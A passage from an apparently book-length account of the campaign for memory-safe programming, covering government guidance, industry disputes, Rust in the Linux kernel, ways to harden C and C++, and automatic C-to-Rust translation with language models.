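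Several US officials took part, including one from CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Participants agreed that the government could ask each supplier for a memory-safety roadmap, a plan for removing unsafe code from its products over time. They also agreed that it could not refuse to buy unsafe software altogether, since no router, for example, was fully memory-safe.

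### Six documents without legal force

Two weeks later the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, issued the first of six main documents, none of them binding, in which American agencies and their allies called for memory-safe languages.

NSA (2022) published its information sheet alone on 10 November, for people who write and run software. It advised organisations to "consider making a strategic shift" from C and C++ to a memory-safe language when possible. The revised version, NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023), acknowledged that programmers would need retraining and would work less efficiently at first, and that newly hired experts in a safe language would still have to learn how the existing program worked. It also warned of "considerable performance overhead" from bounds checks, but noted that careful C programmers add similar checks by hand. The warning probably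 overstated the problem for Rust, since the checks made little difference in most of the tests described earlier.

CISA, NSA and the FBI followed on 13 April 2023 with "Secure by Design", a set of principles that they wrote with agencies from several other countries, including Australia, Canada and the UK. Under these principles, software makers should remove whole classes of flaw before release instead of leaving users to install patches. According to SecurityWeek, memory-safe languages came first on the list of recommended practices. The agencies conceded that the principles would probably make software more expensive to develop, but expected makers to save on maintenance and patching.

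The third document, CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), took up the idea from the October meeting. Eight agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand issued it in December 2023. They addressed senior executives at every software maker and urged each company to publish a roadmap with six elements:

- phases with dates and expected results
- a date after which the company would write new code only in memory-safe languages
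- a plan for training programmers
- a plan for dealing with outside libraries in C and C++
- regular public updates, perhaps every three or six months
- a promise to state the type of error behind every flaw that the company lists in the public catalogue

The last element would help fill a gap in the evidence. Consumer Reports had noted that Apple's security bulletins, for instance, gave too little detail to distinguish memory-safety flaws from other mistakes.

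The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap, because they considered unsafe memory "fundamentally a business strategy problem". They acknowledged that the change would take years and significant investment. They advised companies to start with small new projects and to run a rewritten component alongside the old one until both gave the same results.

In February 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report addressed to engineers instead of executives. It called on makers to build new products in memory-safe languages and to rewrite the riskiest functions and libraries of old ones. It made an exception for spacecraft, whose software needs close access to the hardware, predictable timing and no garbage collector. C, C++ and Rust all meet these conditions, but nobody had yet proven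 Rust in space systems. ONCD suggested that builders of such systems consider formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets a requirement) and chips that detect memory errors.

The second half of the ONCD report addressed Anderson's problem that buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. ONCD asked researchers to develop measures of software security, so that buyers could compare products and makers would have a reason to invest in security. It admitted that developing such measures was one of the hardest open problems in the field.

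The fifth document, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), had the strongest language. It was published in October and was mainly for makers of software used in critical infrastructure. The agencies called it "dangerous" to start a new product line in C or C++ where a safe language was readily available. They also called it dangerous for a maker with existing products in an unsafe language to have no published roadmap by 1 January 2026. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt. The guide "imposes no requirement" to avoid any of these practices, according to its introduction.

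After receiving 78 public comments, the agencies issued a second version in January 2025. *Product Security Bad Practices* (CISA and FBI, 2025) kept the deadline only as a recommendation that makers publish a roadmap by the end of 2025. The advice on new products became firmer. The agencies had first accepted protective hardware as an alternative to a safe language, but now they told makers to write new product lines in safe languages and treated hardware and compiler protections as a way to limit the damage in the meantime. CISA (2025) again described the guide as voluntary, and encouraged makers outside critical infrastructure to follow it too.

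A month later the same two agencies published an alert about buffer overflows, the kind of flaw the Morris worm had exploited in 1988. According to *CISA, FBI publish secure by design alert on memory safety* (Livesay, 2025), they complained that many manufacturers still used unsafe practices even though effective, well-documented remedies existed.

NSA and CISA issued the sixth document in June 2025, under a new administration, and it was milder. NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider whether safe languages were "practical for their circumstances", and stressed that nobody had to rewrite all their existing code. The agencies did ask makers of software for national security systems and critical infrastructure to plan for safe languages and begin using them. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025) reported that they also wanted employers to put these languages in their job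 requirements, so that universities would see a demand for them. The guide included a new figure from Microsoft: the share of its flaws that involved memory safety had fallen from 70 percent in 2016 to 50 percent. As with Android, the share alone doesn't show how much Microsoft had improved.

In 2025 running costs still mattered to some users. Stuart Madnick of MIT told Bloomberg that faster and cheaper computers had made the speed of C and C++ less important for many applications. But he thought speed could still matter for some defence systems, and for programs that need enormous computing power, such as some AI models, where a small gain in efficiency saves a lot of money (Fozi, 2025, *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages*).

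### The deadline, federal purchasing and European law

Software makers that had no roadmap by 1 January 2026 broke no rule and faced no penalty. The agencies had asked companies to publish their roadmaps rather than file them with the government, and it is unclear how many did so in time. Counting the published roadmaps would also overstate success, because the agencies wanted evidence that each plan would substantially reduce memory-safety flaws and that the maker was making a reasonable effort to follow it.

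CISA had changed by then. In June 2025 its *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* still presented Secure by Design as an active programme, with memory-safe languages as "a central component". But Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the programme's leaders, had left in April. In July two Democratic lawmakers, mainly worried about election security, complained of cuts and a "significant reshaping of the agency's personnel and mission", as Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in Bloomberg's newsletter. CISA replied that it was getting "back on mission".

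The US government's purchasing rules could have put more pressure on software makers. Under a 2022 policy, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to attest on a form that they followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting programmers' computers and checking code for flaws. The form did not require them to state which language a product was written in. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what assurances to ask for.

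The European Union did pass a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2024. It covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Makers have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the Act, the duty to report flaws that attackers are actively using starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

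The Act does not require a memory-safe language. Its requirements include limiting the ways attackers can get into a product and using suitable mitigations, so a company can comply with well-protected C++. The Act will probably affect the choice of language indirectly. Makers have to fix flaws for years at their own expense, which makes a language that prevents most of those flaws a better investment.

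### The dispute with the software industry

BSA, a trade association for makers of business software, raised the most detailed objections. Its members include Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Cisco. In September 2023 it published a paper that called for "strategic adoption" of memory-safe languages, and that November it repeated the main points in a letter to the White House. BSA (2023) agreed that safe languages could improve security and that companies should not unreasonably delay adopting them. But it wanted to prioritize new code, and warned that moving old code might replace one risk with another and might not be the best use of a limited security budget. It added that some hardware could not run other languages and that AI could not yet do most of the conversion, which was a fair judgement of the models of 2023.

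The September paper also maintained that many companies had already dealt with the risks by scanning their code, that many programmers had no experience of safe languages, and that customers were slow to install new versions. Researchers at the Atlantic Council answered it point by point in DFRLab's *The Great Despiser* (2024). They replied that:

- nobody had proposed converting all existing code
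- Apple, Google and Microsoft still had large numbers of memory-safety flaws after years of scanning and testing
- Java, Python, JavaScript and C# are all memory-safe and are the four most popular languages, so only Rust was unfamiliar
- customers' slowness to update would be an equally good argument against issuing patches

The researchers had few objections to BSA's conclusions, but they criticised BSA for offering no data when its members were well placed to supply some. They also criticised the government because no federal agency had seriously tried to list the most critical software or estimate the cost of rewriting it.

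BSA had a better case about the danger of rewriting than DFRLab allowed, because a rewrite replaces old code, in which people have already found many of the flaws, with new code whose flaws have yet to be found. DFRLab had replied that memory-safety flaws made up more than two thirds of all flaws in large programs, and that BSA had named no risk of similar size from safe languages.

Suppose a program had 100 flaws when it was new, 70 of them memory-safety flaws. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 14 are left after five years. A rewrite in a memory-safe language removes them all, but it adds about 30 new ones if the programmers make other kinds of mistake as often as before. The program then has more flaws, although the new ones are likely to be less serious. In a project like OpenSSL, where flaws last about seven years on average, a rewrite after five years would reduce the total from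 50 to 30. Participants in the October 2022 meeting also expected a rewrite to increase logic errors for a while, and most favoured replacing components one at a time.

BSA's preference for new code therefore suits Android better than OpenSSL. DFRLab also saw limits to this preference, arguing that some existing programs are so critical that rewriting them would do more good than hoping new, safer programs become equally important.

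The two sides were close enough that BSA's *Memory-Safe Language an Opportunity to Improve Software Security* (2024) welcomed the ONCD report when it came out. BSA was less enthusiastic about the "Bad Practices" guide. BSA (2024) thought there were "clearer and more effective ways" to reach the same goals and asked how the guide fitted with the attestation form and existing federal standards, according to Livesay's *BSA seeks details on alignment of CISA bad practices guide* (2024).

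Companies objected to advice they were free to ignore partly because it might not have stayed voluntary. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, called the guide controversial and reported that people in the industry saw it as a possible first step towards making software companies legally liable for flaws. A customer's lawyer can quote the FBI once it has called a practice dangerous. The Cybersecurity Coalition, another industry group, had asked for a "safe harbor" to protect makers of legacy code from such claims. It argued that forcing companies to rewrite everything could do more harm than good in the short term.

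### Stroustrup defends C++

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++ in 1979, objected for a different reason. NSA had grouped C and C++ together as having little or no built-in protection. In December 2022, less than a month after NSA's first information sheet, he sent a reply to the committee that maintains the C++ standard (Stroustrup 2022, *A call to action*). He wrote that he had worked for decades to make C++ safer and did not consider any of the languages on NSA's list better for the range of uses he cared about, according to Slashdot's *Rust Safety Is Not Superior To C++, Bjarne Stroustrup Says*.

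In March 2024, after the ONCD report, he told InfoWorld's Krill that the government's writers seemed "oblivious of the strengths of contemporary C++" and of efforts to provide strong safety guarantees. He credited them with recognising that a language is only one part of a programmer's set of tools.

The agencies had partly answered him already. In their December 2023 paper, they listed several projects to make C and C++ safer and recommended such measures for code that could not yet move to another language. But they thought even the most experienced programmers would keep making memory errors, and that training should only be a temporary measure until stronger controls were in place. CISA and its partners contrasted code that manages memory properly most of the time with a language that ensures proper memory management all the time.

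Modern C++ has features that make many memory errors much less likely, so it is unfair to judge it by C programs from the 1980s. But the language lets programmers ignore those features, and a buyer or government agency has no easy way to check that thousands of programmers have used them consistently. Android's C++ programmers had modern tools and heavy testing, but their code had far more memory-safety flaws per line than their colleagues' Rust code.

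### What the campaign changed

The campaign cannot have caused the earliest moves to safe languages, which came before it. Mozilla put its Rust style engine into Firefox in 2017, Microsoft recommended Rust in 2019, and Android began moving its new code to safe languages at about the same time. Android's yearly count of memory-safety flaws fell by 187 between 2019 and 2024. About three quarters of that drop (138) had happened by the end of 2022, seven weeks after NSA published its first sheet.

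At first the influence ran mostly from the companies to the agencies. The December 2023 paper relied on Microsoft's and Chromium's counts of about 70 percent. It also relied on a Mozilla study in which 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory-safety flaws, and on a Google team's finding that such flaws made up 67 percent of those used in zero-day attacks in 2021. The agencies thanked Microsoft for its contributions to the paper. In a separate article, CISA called on the industry not to put the problem off for another decade and named Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla as companies that already used Rust.

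The best-documented effect was on C++. Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed the language, quoted the NSA's advice near the start of a December 2022 paper. In January 2023 the group that advises on the future of C++, which includes Stroustrup, backed changing the language itself to make it safer, as Slashdot's *Can C++ Be Safer?* reported. By February 2025 he was urging the C++ standards committee to "do something significant and be seen to do it", partly in response to "unprecedented, serious attacks on C++", in a note quoted by The Register's Claburn. Some of this pressure came from the many companies and programmers who had become enthusiastic about Rust. But Stroustrup answered the agencies by name within weeks, which is hard to explain if they had no influence.

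The ONCD report also had some effect on researchers and on Washington. It inspired a National Academies workshop in Seattle in July 2024, attended by dozens of scientists, engineers and mathematicians, according to the White House's *Technical Community Convenes to Accelerate Innovation on Memory Safe Technologies* (2024). But Congress's appropriations committees had already asked ONCD for a briefing on memory safety as part of the 2023 budget, as the White House (2024) noted when it released the report. The report was therefore partly a result of political attention as well as a cause of it.

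The evidence on funding is weaker. In March 2024 Prossimo, a non-profit project that rewrites important internet software in memory-safe languages, announced in *White House, Craig Newmark Support Memory Safe Software* (Gran, 2024) that the White House had endorsed such languages and that the philanthropist Craig Newmark was supporting its work. The two events were close together, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. A UK programme to develop chips that protect memory received £70 million of public money and £117 million from industry, but it shipped its first prototype in January 2022, before the campaign began.

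The campaign plausibly changed minds inside companies, but that is a guess. An engineer at a small company has no data like Google's, and may find it easier to persuade a manager with a paper from eight security agencies. The request for an executive's signature was meant to get senior leaders' attention. Leaders of large technology companies endorsed the ONCD report in statements that the White House (2024) released the same day, but a public endorsement commits a company to little. Better evidence would be companies that had no plans for a safe language before 2022 and then published a roadmap, paid for training and began writing code in a safe language. If the campaign mattered, it probably mattered most to such companies, because the largest ones had already started. Much work remained, since a joint count by CISA and three partner agencies found code in unsafe languages in more than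 half of 172 critical open-source projects, according to ITPro's *Most open source projects fail to use memory-safe programming languages*.

The agencies seem to have had the least effect on procurement. Participants in the October 2022 meeting had suggested that the government ask for a roadmap when it bought software, which would have given suppliers a direct commercial reason to write one. The agencies instead asked for roadmaps in public guidance, and the attestation form did not include the request. The difficulty was partly technical. The February 2025 article introduced by Light Blue Touchpaper argued that buyers and makers still had no shared way to specify memory-safety requirements without naming a particular technology. A contract that required Rust would exclude a safe product written in Java, while one that required "memory-safe software" would not specify how many unsafe blocks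 and old C libraries the product could contain.

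## 2022 to 2026: opposition and other ways to make C and C++ safe

The agencies wrote mainly for companies, where an executive can order a change of language. But in the Linux kernel, which runs on Android phones and most servers, each maintainer decides which changes to accept in their part of the code, and Linus Torvalds has the final say. Almost all of the kernel is in C, and some maintainers wanted to keep it that way.

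Linux 6.1, released in December 2022, was the first version of the kernel to support Rust. The developers wanted to find out whether the language was worth the tradeoffs "technically, procedurally and socially", as Miguel Ojeda (2025), who leads the Rust for Linux project, recalled in *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*. If the experiment went badly, they would remove Rust.

### Who maintains the joins

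A driver, the code that operates a device such as a graphics card, constantly calls other parts of the kernel. Before a Rust driver can do this, somebody has to write an "abstraction", a layer of Rust around a C interface. The layer contains most of the unsafe blocks, so drivers need few of their own. But whenever C programmers change the interface, somebody has to update the layer too.

Arguments about Rust wore people out. Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the project's maintainers, resigned in August 2024 after almost four years, saying he no longer had the energy for "nontechnical nonsense". In his message, quoted in Greg Kroah-Hartman's reply on the kernel mailing list, he repeated that nobody wanted to force others to learn Rust or stop them from changing C code.

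The worst dispute was over direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device move data in and out of memory without involving the processor. Almost every driver needs it. In January 2025, a developer proposed a small Rust layer for DMA (Corbet, 2025, *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*). Christoph Hellwig, who helps maintain the C code for DMA, answered "No rust code in kernel/dma, please", although the proposal put nothing in that directory. The Rust developers offered to maintain the layer themselves, but Hellwig still refused because he thought adding any second language would make Linux "impossible to maintain". He wanted drivers to contain their own wrapper code. Corbet pointed out that developers would then have to repair many drivers one by one each time the C interface changed.

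Hellwig had better reasons than his first reply suggests. In *Re: Rust kernel policy* (Hellwig, 2025), he wrote that he would love a more memory-safe kernel and could deal with Rust himself. But kernel developers often improve Linux by changing an interface and updating all the code that uses it. If some of that code is in a language they don't know, they can no longer do this alone. Hellwig had worked on mixed-language programs and remembered constantly rewriting code from one language to the other and back. He also argued that fixing the kernel's existing memory-safety problems required work on the existing code, which new Rust drivers would leave unchanged.

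Maintainers were also short of time. *Learning From Developers* (2026), a study of how Linux developers review each other's changes, found that 53.2 percent of the proposals it examined received no review, and attributed this to a lack of experts. A second language makes this worse if the few experts cannot read it. Theodore Ts'o, another longtime kernel developer, wrote to the mailing list that one set of Rust abstractions for file systems was too complex to reasonably expect C programmers to understand.

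The Rust developers promised that C programmers could ignore Rust and even break Rust code. A reader of Corbet's article doubted that this would work. Torvalds will not release a kernel that fails to build, so a change to C code that breaks Rust code may have to wait until somebody fixes the Rust code. One developer said that a Rust build problem had already delayed some changes for version 6.14. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, said the problem was a fault in the tools, which people had missed over the holidays.

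Kroah-Hartman had seen almost every kernel bug fix for more than 15 years. In the policy debate, he wrote that most of the bugs, by number though not by severity, came from "stupid little corner cases in C" that don't exist in Rust. Without those bugs, overworked maintainers would have more time to work on mistakes in logic. He also thought that designing Rust abstractions forced maintainers to clean up confusing C interfaces, which helped C programmers too. He accepted that mixed-language programs are hard to maintain, but thought kernel developers had coped with worse.

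Torvalds settled the matter on 20 February 2025 by ruling that maintainers who disliked Rust could ignore it, and that the Rust developers would repair their abstractions whenever the C code changed. But those who did ignore it would have no say in the Rust code and could not stop it from using their interfaces.

The ruling gave most of the work of connecting the two languages to the people who wanted Rust. This made Rust easier to accept, but it also showed that some of the work of switching recurs, because somebody has to keep the connections working as long as the kernel contains both languages.

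### The end of the experiment

In December 2025 the kernel's leading maintainers met and agreed that the Rust experiment had succeeded. According to LWN's *Leading items*, millions of Android devices were already running a kernel with a Rust component, and the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, said his part of the kernel was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C. He thought the core of the kernel should wait another year or two before depending on Rust. Ojeda reported that Rust had attracted new developers and maintainers, which partly eases the worry about reviewers, although the newcomers still had to learn the kernel.

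Kroah-Hartman told the meeting that Rust drivers were proving far safer than C ones, and that nobody had yet listed a flaw in the kernel's Rust code in the public catalogue. The first listing came within weeks, for a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that carries messages between Android programs. Binder keeps lists of programs to notify when another program dies. While shutting down one of these lists, it moved the entries to a temporary list and released the lock that protected them. Another thread could then remove an entry, because the removal code assumed that the lock still protected it. With two threads changing the same links at once, the list could become corrupted. The removal was in an unsafe block, so the compiler could not check the assumption.

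*XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar mistakes in ten Rust drivers. Its tool runs two operations one after the other, in both orders, and then runs them at the same time. If the result of the simultaneous run matches neither order, the operations probably interfered with each other. In 1,654 such tests, the tool found two previously unknown bugs, one of them in Binder. Rust's rules do not prevent this kind of mistake even in ordinary code, because a sequence of accesses can be wrong even when each one is properly locked.

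Xu and colleagues counted 50,703 lines of Rust in the kernel in September 2026, including 19,726 in drivers, up from 95 in early 2024. Kroah-Hartman put the kernel's C code at 30 million lines, so Rust makes up about 0.17 percent of the total. Rust's designers are still adding features that the kernel needs. The Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* reported in November 2026 that the list of goals for this work had grown from one to thirteen in two years.

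### Checks in the C++ standard library

Even if every new driver were written in Rust, the kernel's 30 million lines of C would remain. Watson and colleagues (2025), researchers from universities and industry, cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code costs about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that price, rewriting the kernel would cost about $30 billion. Several newer methods keep the old code and make it safer.

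The easiest way to make C++ safer is to add bounds checks to its standard library. Modern C++ programs often keep data in containers, which are ready-made lists and tables from this library. The ordinary library may not check that a requested item is inside the container, but a "hardened" version does, and stops the program if the item is outside.

Watson and colleagues report that Google turned these checks on throughout its C++ software and that the checks slowed it by less than 1 percent. SoftBound slowed C programs far more because it had to track the bounds of every pointer, whereas a container already stores its own length. A company can turn on the checks by recompiling its code, though it then has to fix the bugs they expose. But the library cannot check arrays that a program accesses through ordinary pointers, and bounds checks don't prevent use-after-free errors.

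### Safe C++ and Profiles

Two proposals would have changed the C++ language itself. Safe C++, which Sean Baxter and Christian Mazakas published in September 2024, added Rust's borrowing rules to C++. In functions marked as safe, the compiler would reject code that might break memory safety. Programmers would not need to connect their C++ code to a second language, but existing code would become safe only if they rewrote it with new kinds of reference and a new standard library.

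Bjarne Stroustrup and others on the C++ committee preferred Profiles, which are named sets of rules that a programmer asks the compiler to enforce. One profile might forbid pointer arithmetic, and another might add bounds checks. Profiles are meant to make existing code safer with few changes. Programmers can exempt code that has to break a rule.

Critics doubt that Profiles can reliably prevent use-after-free errors without the extra information that Rust programmers supply. When a function returns a reference, its Rust declaration specifies which inputs the result may refer to. An ordinary C++ declaration doesn't, so the compiler has to use either strict assumptions, which reject a lot of correct code, or lenient ones, which miss errors.

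At a meeting in November 2024, more committee members favoured Profiles than Safe C++, and Baxter gave up on Safe C++ in 2025. The committee also left Profiles out of the 2026 version of C++ and chose to develop them separately. It did include the hardened library, which programmers could already use.

### Fil-C

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, makes existing C and C++ programs memory-safe with few or no changes to their source code. It keeps a hidden record of the memory that each pointer may use and frees memory with a garbage collector. A compiled program stops if it reads outside an object or uses one after freeing it. Its approach resembles CCured's but does not require programmers to annotate their code.

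In *Memory Safety Absolutists*, Sarnacki (2026) hopes that popular C programs will adopt Fil-C, but lists three drawbacks: some programs run a few times slower, all need a garbage collector, and none can link to libraries built with an ordinary compiler. Many small programs could run several times slower without anyone noticing. But these drawbacks would usually be unacceptable in a kernel or a browser engine, where Rust is most useful.

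Supporters of Fil-C, including Pizlo, reply that Rust is the less safe choice because it allows unsafe blocks. Sarnacki answers by asking whether it is better to prevent 99.9 percent of flaws in all programs or every flaw in 90 percent of them. If every program has the same number of flaws, the first option leaves 0.1 percent of them and the second leaves 10 percent. Sarnacki admits that the numbers are invented. They also overstate the case for Rust, because Rust protects only code written or rewritten in it, while Fil-C can protect an old program as soon as somebody recompiles it.

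### Memory tagging

Some newer processors have memory tagging, which gives each object and the pointers to it a matching number, or tag. Arm's version stores a 4-bit tag, which has 16 possible values, for every 16 bytes of memory. Suppose an object and its pointer both have tag 5. When the program frees the object, the system changes the memory's tag to 9. If the program then uses the old pointer, the processor detects the mismatch and can stop the program. The tags take up space equal to about 3 percent of the memory they protect, and checking them takes some time.

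Google's Pixel 8 phone offered tagging as an option in 2023. Apple built a stronger form into the iPhone 17 in 2025 and turned it on by default for the kernel and many system programs. The software that allocates memory assigns the tags, so most applications need few changes, but users need new phones.

If tags are random, a bad access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. An attacker who needs one such access and tries it on 1,000 phones would succeed on about 62 and probably crash the rest, which might alert the phone's maker. An attack that needs three independent matches has a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding. But an attacker who can read the tags doesn't have to guess, so Watson and colleagues class tagging with the weaker protections.

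Partial protections can be hard to combine. Laramore and colleagues paired Checked C, a version of C with bounds checks, with memory allocators that prevent use-after-free errors. The combination covered five of their six categories of memory error. But when they paired Checked C with a software form of tagging, programs crashed immediately because the two handled memory in conflicting ways.

### CHERI

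CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer contains an address, the limits of the memory it may use, and what the program may do there. The processor checks each access and prevents programs from forging pointers or widening their limits. This stops every out-of-bounds access, whereas tagging can miss some by chance. CHERI needs an additional mechanism for use-after-free errors, such as searching memory for old pointers and disabling them before the program reuses the space.

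Most C and C++ code needs few or no changes to run on CHERI. Developers have adapted the operating system FreeBSD, the web server nginx and the KDE desktop to Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, which came out of the UK programme to develop safer chips. Microsoft developed CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices. Watson and colleagues expected the first products with CHERI to ship as early as 2026.

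CHERI's main obstacle is that it needs new chips. Larger pointers use more memory, the extra circuits take up chip space, and disabling old pointers takes time. Chip makers also have little reason to pay for this before customers ask for it, and software makers have little reason to prepare for chips that hardly anyone owns.

| Route | Errors it stops | Running cost | Switching cost | Main backers |
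|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | Out-of-bounds access to containers | Under 1% at Google | Recompiling and fixing exposed bugs | Google, C++ committee |
| Profiles | Depends on the rules chosen | Depends on the checks added | Correcting or exempting old code | Stroustrup, C++ committee |
| Safe C++ (abandoned) | Spatial and temporal errors in code marked safe | Probably similar to Rust's | Rewriting code in the new form | Baxter |
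| Fil-C | Spatial and temporal errors | Sometimes a few times slower | Recompiling the program and all its libraries | Pizlo |
| Memory tagging | Most spatial and temporal errors, but not reliably | About 3% more memory, plus some time | New chips and a new allocator | Arm, Apple, Google |
| CHERI | Spatial errors, and temporal ones with an extra mechanism | Larger pointers, plus time to disable old ones | New chips, recompiling and a few changes | Arm, Microsoft, UK government |

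### The missing standard

A buyer who wants memory safety would have to compare all these routes with each other and with Rust. Watson and colleagues argue that this is one reason demand is weak. A customer may be willing to pay more for a safer product, but has no agreed way to ask for one or to check that a supplier has delivered it. The supplier cannot easily judge how much better a strong protection is than a weak one, so it may choose the weak one because it costs less. It can also truthfully say that it follows industry best practice, because most of its competitors use unsafe languages too.

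They propose a standard that describes levels of protection without naming a product. "Strong memory safety" would mean reliably preventing a broad set of errors, and a supplier could achieve it using either Rust or CHERI. Tagging and address randomization would count as weaker, intermediate steps. A government could then require, for example, that phones have at least weak protection within five years and strong protection within 15, or that all network equipment shipped after 2034 have strong protection.

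A standard would help buyers recognise secure software, but it would do less to prevent losses that fall on other people. A buyer whose insecure router is used to attack somebody else has little reason to pay for a better one, even if it is clearly labelled. Watson and colleagues recognise this and see the standard as groundwork for purchasing rules, subsidies or liability laws. Several of them work on CHERI, which would benefit from a standard that treats it as equal to a safe language. They also do not measure how many customers would pay for stronger protection if they could identify it.

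### Do these routes delay the change of language?

The argument against these protections is that they make it easier to keep writing C++. A manager who has turned on a hardened library and memory tagging can report fewer successful attacks, and may see no reason to pay for training in Rust. Meanwhile, programmers keep adding flaws that the protections don't fully cover. CISA and the FBI seem to have had this in mind when they accepted such protections only as interim measures.

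The case for other ways to make C and C++ safe is that they protect code nobody will rewrite soon. Kroah-Hartman supported Rust for new drivers and also called the work to make the kernel's C code safer "wonderful and totally needed".

In the earlier example, people find 100 memory-safety flaws a year. A protection for old code that blocks attacks on 80 percent of these flaws would leave 20 usable each year for as long as programmers keep adding flaws at the same rate. If they instead wrote all new code in a safe language, and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, the yearly number would fall to 100 × e^(−1/2.5) ≈ 67 after one year and 14 after five. After about four years, the safe language would leave fewer usable flaws than the protection. With both, about 13 usable flaws a year would remain after one year and 3 after five. In a project like OpenSSL, where flaws last about seven years, the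 safe language would take more than 11 years to do better than the protection.

So protecting old code helps most in the first years, and writing new code in a memory-safe language helps more later. A company that only protects its old code will probably end up with more flaws than one that does both. CHERI could be an exception if it became common, because it would block nearly all attacks that exploit memory errors, in both old and new code. Programmers would then have less need to leave C for security. But those errors would still cause crashes, and Rust's compiler would catch most of them before release.

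These protections show little sign so far of having delayed Rust at the organisations that use both. Google hardened its C++ library while Android's programmers were moving to Rust, and Apple promotes both tagging and its own safe language, Swift. In November 2026 the developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, released a test version with their first Rust component but left its C core in place (Whittaker, 2026, *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1*). A smaller company may be able to afford only one approach, and the protections for old code are usually easier to adopt.

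Even simple safety measures for C can meet resistance. Hellwig complained that core kernel maintainers were put off by checks for integer overflows, where a calculation produces a number too large to store. He wondered how the kernel could combine Rust's strict rules with C code whose maintainers would not accept much easier ones.

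## 2018 to 2026: automatic translation of old code, and AI that finds its flaws

Engineers designed all the protections for C and C++ on the assumption that nobody would rewrite most old code. Few companies could afford to at the industry estimate of $1,000 a line, and Android's team left its old code alone for much the same reason. Rewriting could cost less if a computer did it.

### What C does not record

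Rust needs information that a C program doesn't contain. Suppose a C library declares this function:

```
char *get_name(struct user *u);
```

A C function might take a user's record and return the address of some text. The caller may have to free the text afterwards, the text may belong to the record and become invalid when the program frees the record, or the text may stay valid until the program ends. The C declaration is the same in all three cases, so programmers learn which one applies from a manual or from reading the code. Rust has a different declaration for each case, because its compiler needs to be told what part of the program owns the text and how long the text lives. A translator therefore has to infer which case the original programmer intended.

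*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) lists several more gaps of this kind. A C function may accept an address without recording what type of data is there, or may change a global variable that other threads also use. The length of an array is often missing too.

C2Rust, a translation tool that appeared in 2018, gets round the problem by keeping C's way of handling memory. This C function returns item `n` of a list:

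```
int item(int *list, int n) {
    return list[n];
}
```

C2Rust turns it into roughly this:

```
unsafe extern "C" fn item(list: *mut i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
    return *list.offset(n as isize);
}
```

The result is valid Rust, but `list` is still a bare address. Neither version checks `n`, so both can read past the end of the list. A Rust programmer would write:

```
fn item(list: &[i32], n: usize) -> i32 {
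    list[n]
}
```

Here `&[i32]` is a reference that carries the list's length, so the program stops if `n` is too large. But now every function that calls `item` has to supply a length too, and so do the functions that call those, so changing one line can require changes throughout the program.

Language models can make such changes, but less reliably. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) notes that C2Rust's output does exactly what the C did but makes extensive use of unsafe code, while language models write natural Rust but may get it wrong. Researchers have tried to combine the two. Sartakov ran C2Rust on iodine, a networking program with about 12,500 lines of C, and then had an AI agent replace the functions one at a time. Each replacement had to compile and pass the tests before it went in. If a test failed, the agent compared records of what the old and new versions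 had done and tried again. A person decided only which part to replace next and how to organise the program.

### DARPA's translation programme

In July 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to fund work on automatic translation through a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The goal was translations as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. In DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), the programme's manager, Dan Wallach, said that anyone could already ask a chatbot to translate C and that the result was "often very good, but not always".

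The models of the time did poorly on whole projects. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reported results from CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects for which people had written safe Rust interfaces and tests. OpenAI's o1 solved 15 percent of them at the first attempt and 37 percent when it could repair its mistakes. Much of the code failed to compile, often because the model had misjudged lifetimes. On a different set of 2,653 C programs, *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-4o's success rate from 54 to 80 percent by feeding errors back to it. The paper also reported that some kinds of security flaw in the C survived in the Rust.

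*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, September 2026) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests TRACTOR's translators. The benchmark has two sets of test programs, with tens in each, and three larger projects. The laboratory released some programs to the competing teams six months in advance and kept others hidden. It measures correctness, safety, style and speed. A translation counts as correct if it gives the same results as the C program on every test input, which is evidence but not proof that the two match. The laboratory publishes the teams' scores separately.

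The safety of translated code turned out to be hard to measure. Counting unsafe blocks is too crude, so the testers modified the Rust compiler to count the operations that require an unsafe block. Even that count can mislead. In one team's output, an unsafe wrapper around a safe function duplicated all of the function's work instead of calling it.

There is also no agreed way for a translator to handle a memory error in the original program. Preserving the error leaves the Rust program no safer, but removing it makes the Rust program behave differently from the original. Okhravi and colleagues think the worst choice is to change the behaviour silently. They regard fully automatic translation as an aspiration and think human judgement is still essential.

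### A plan at $1 a line

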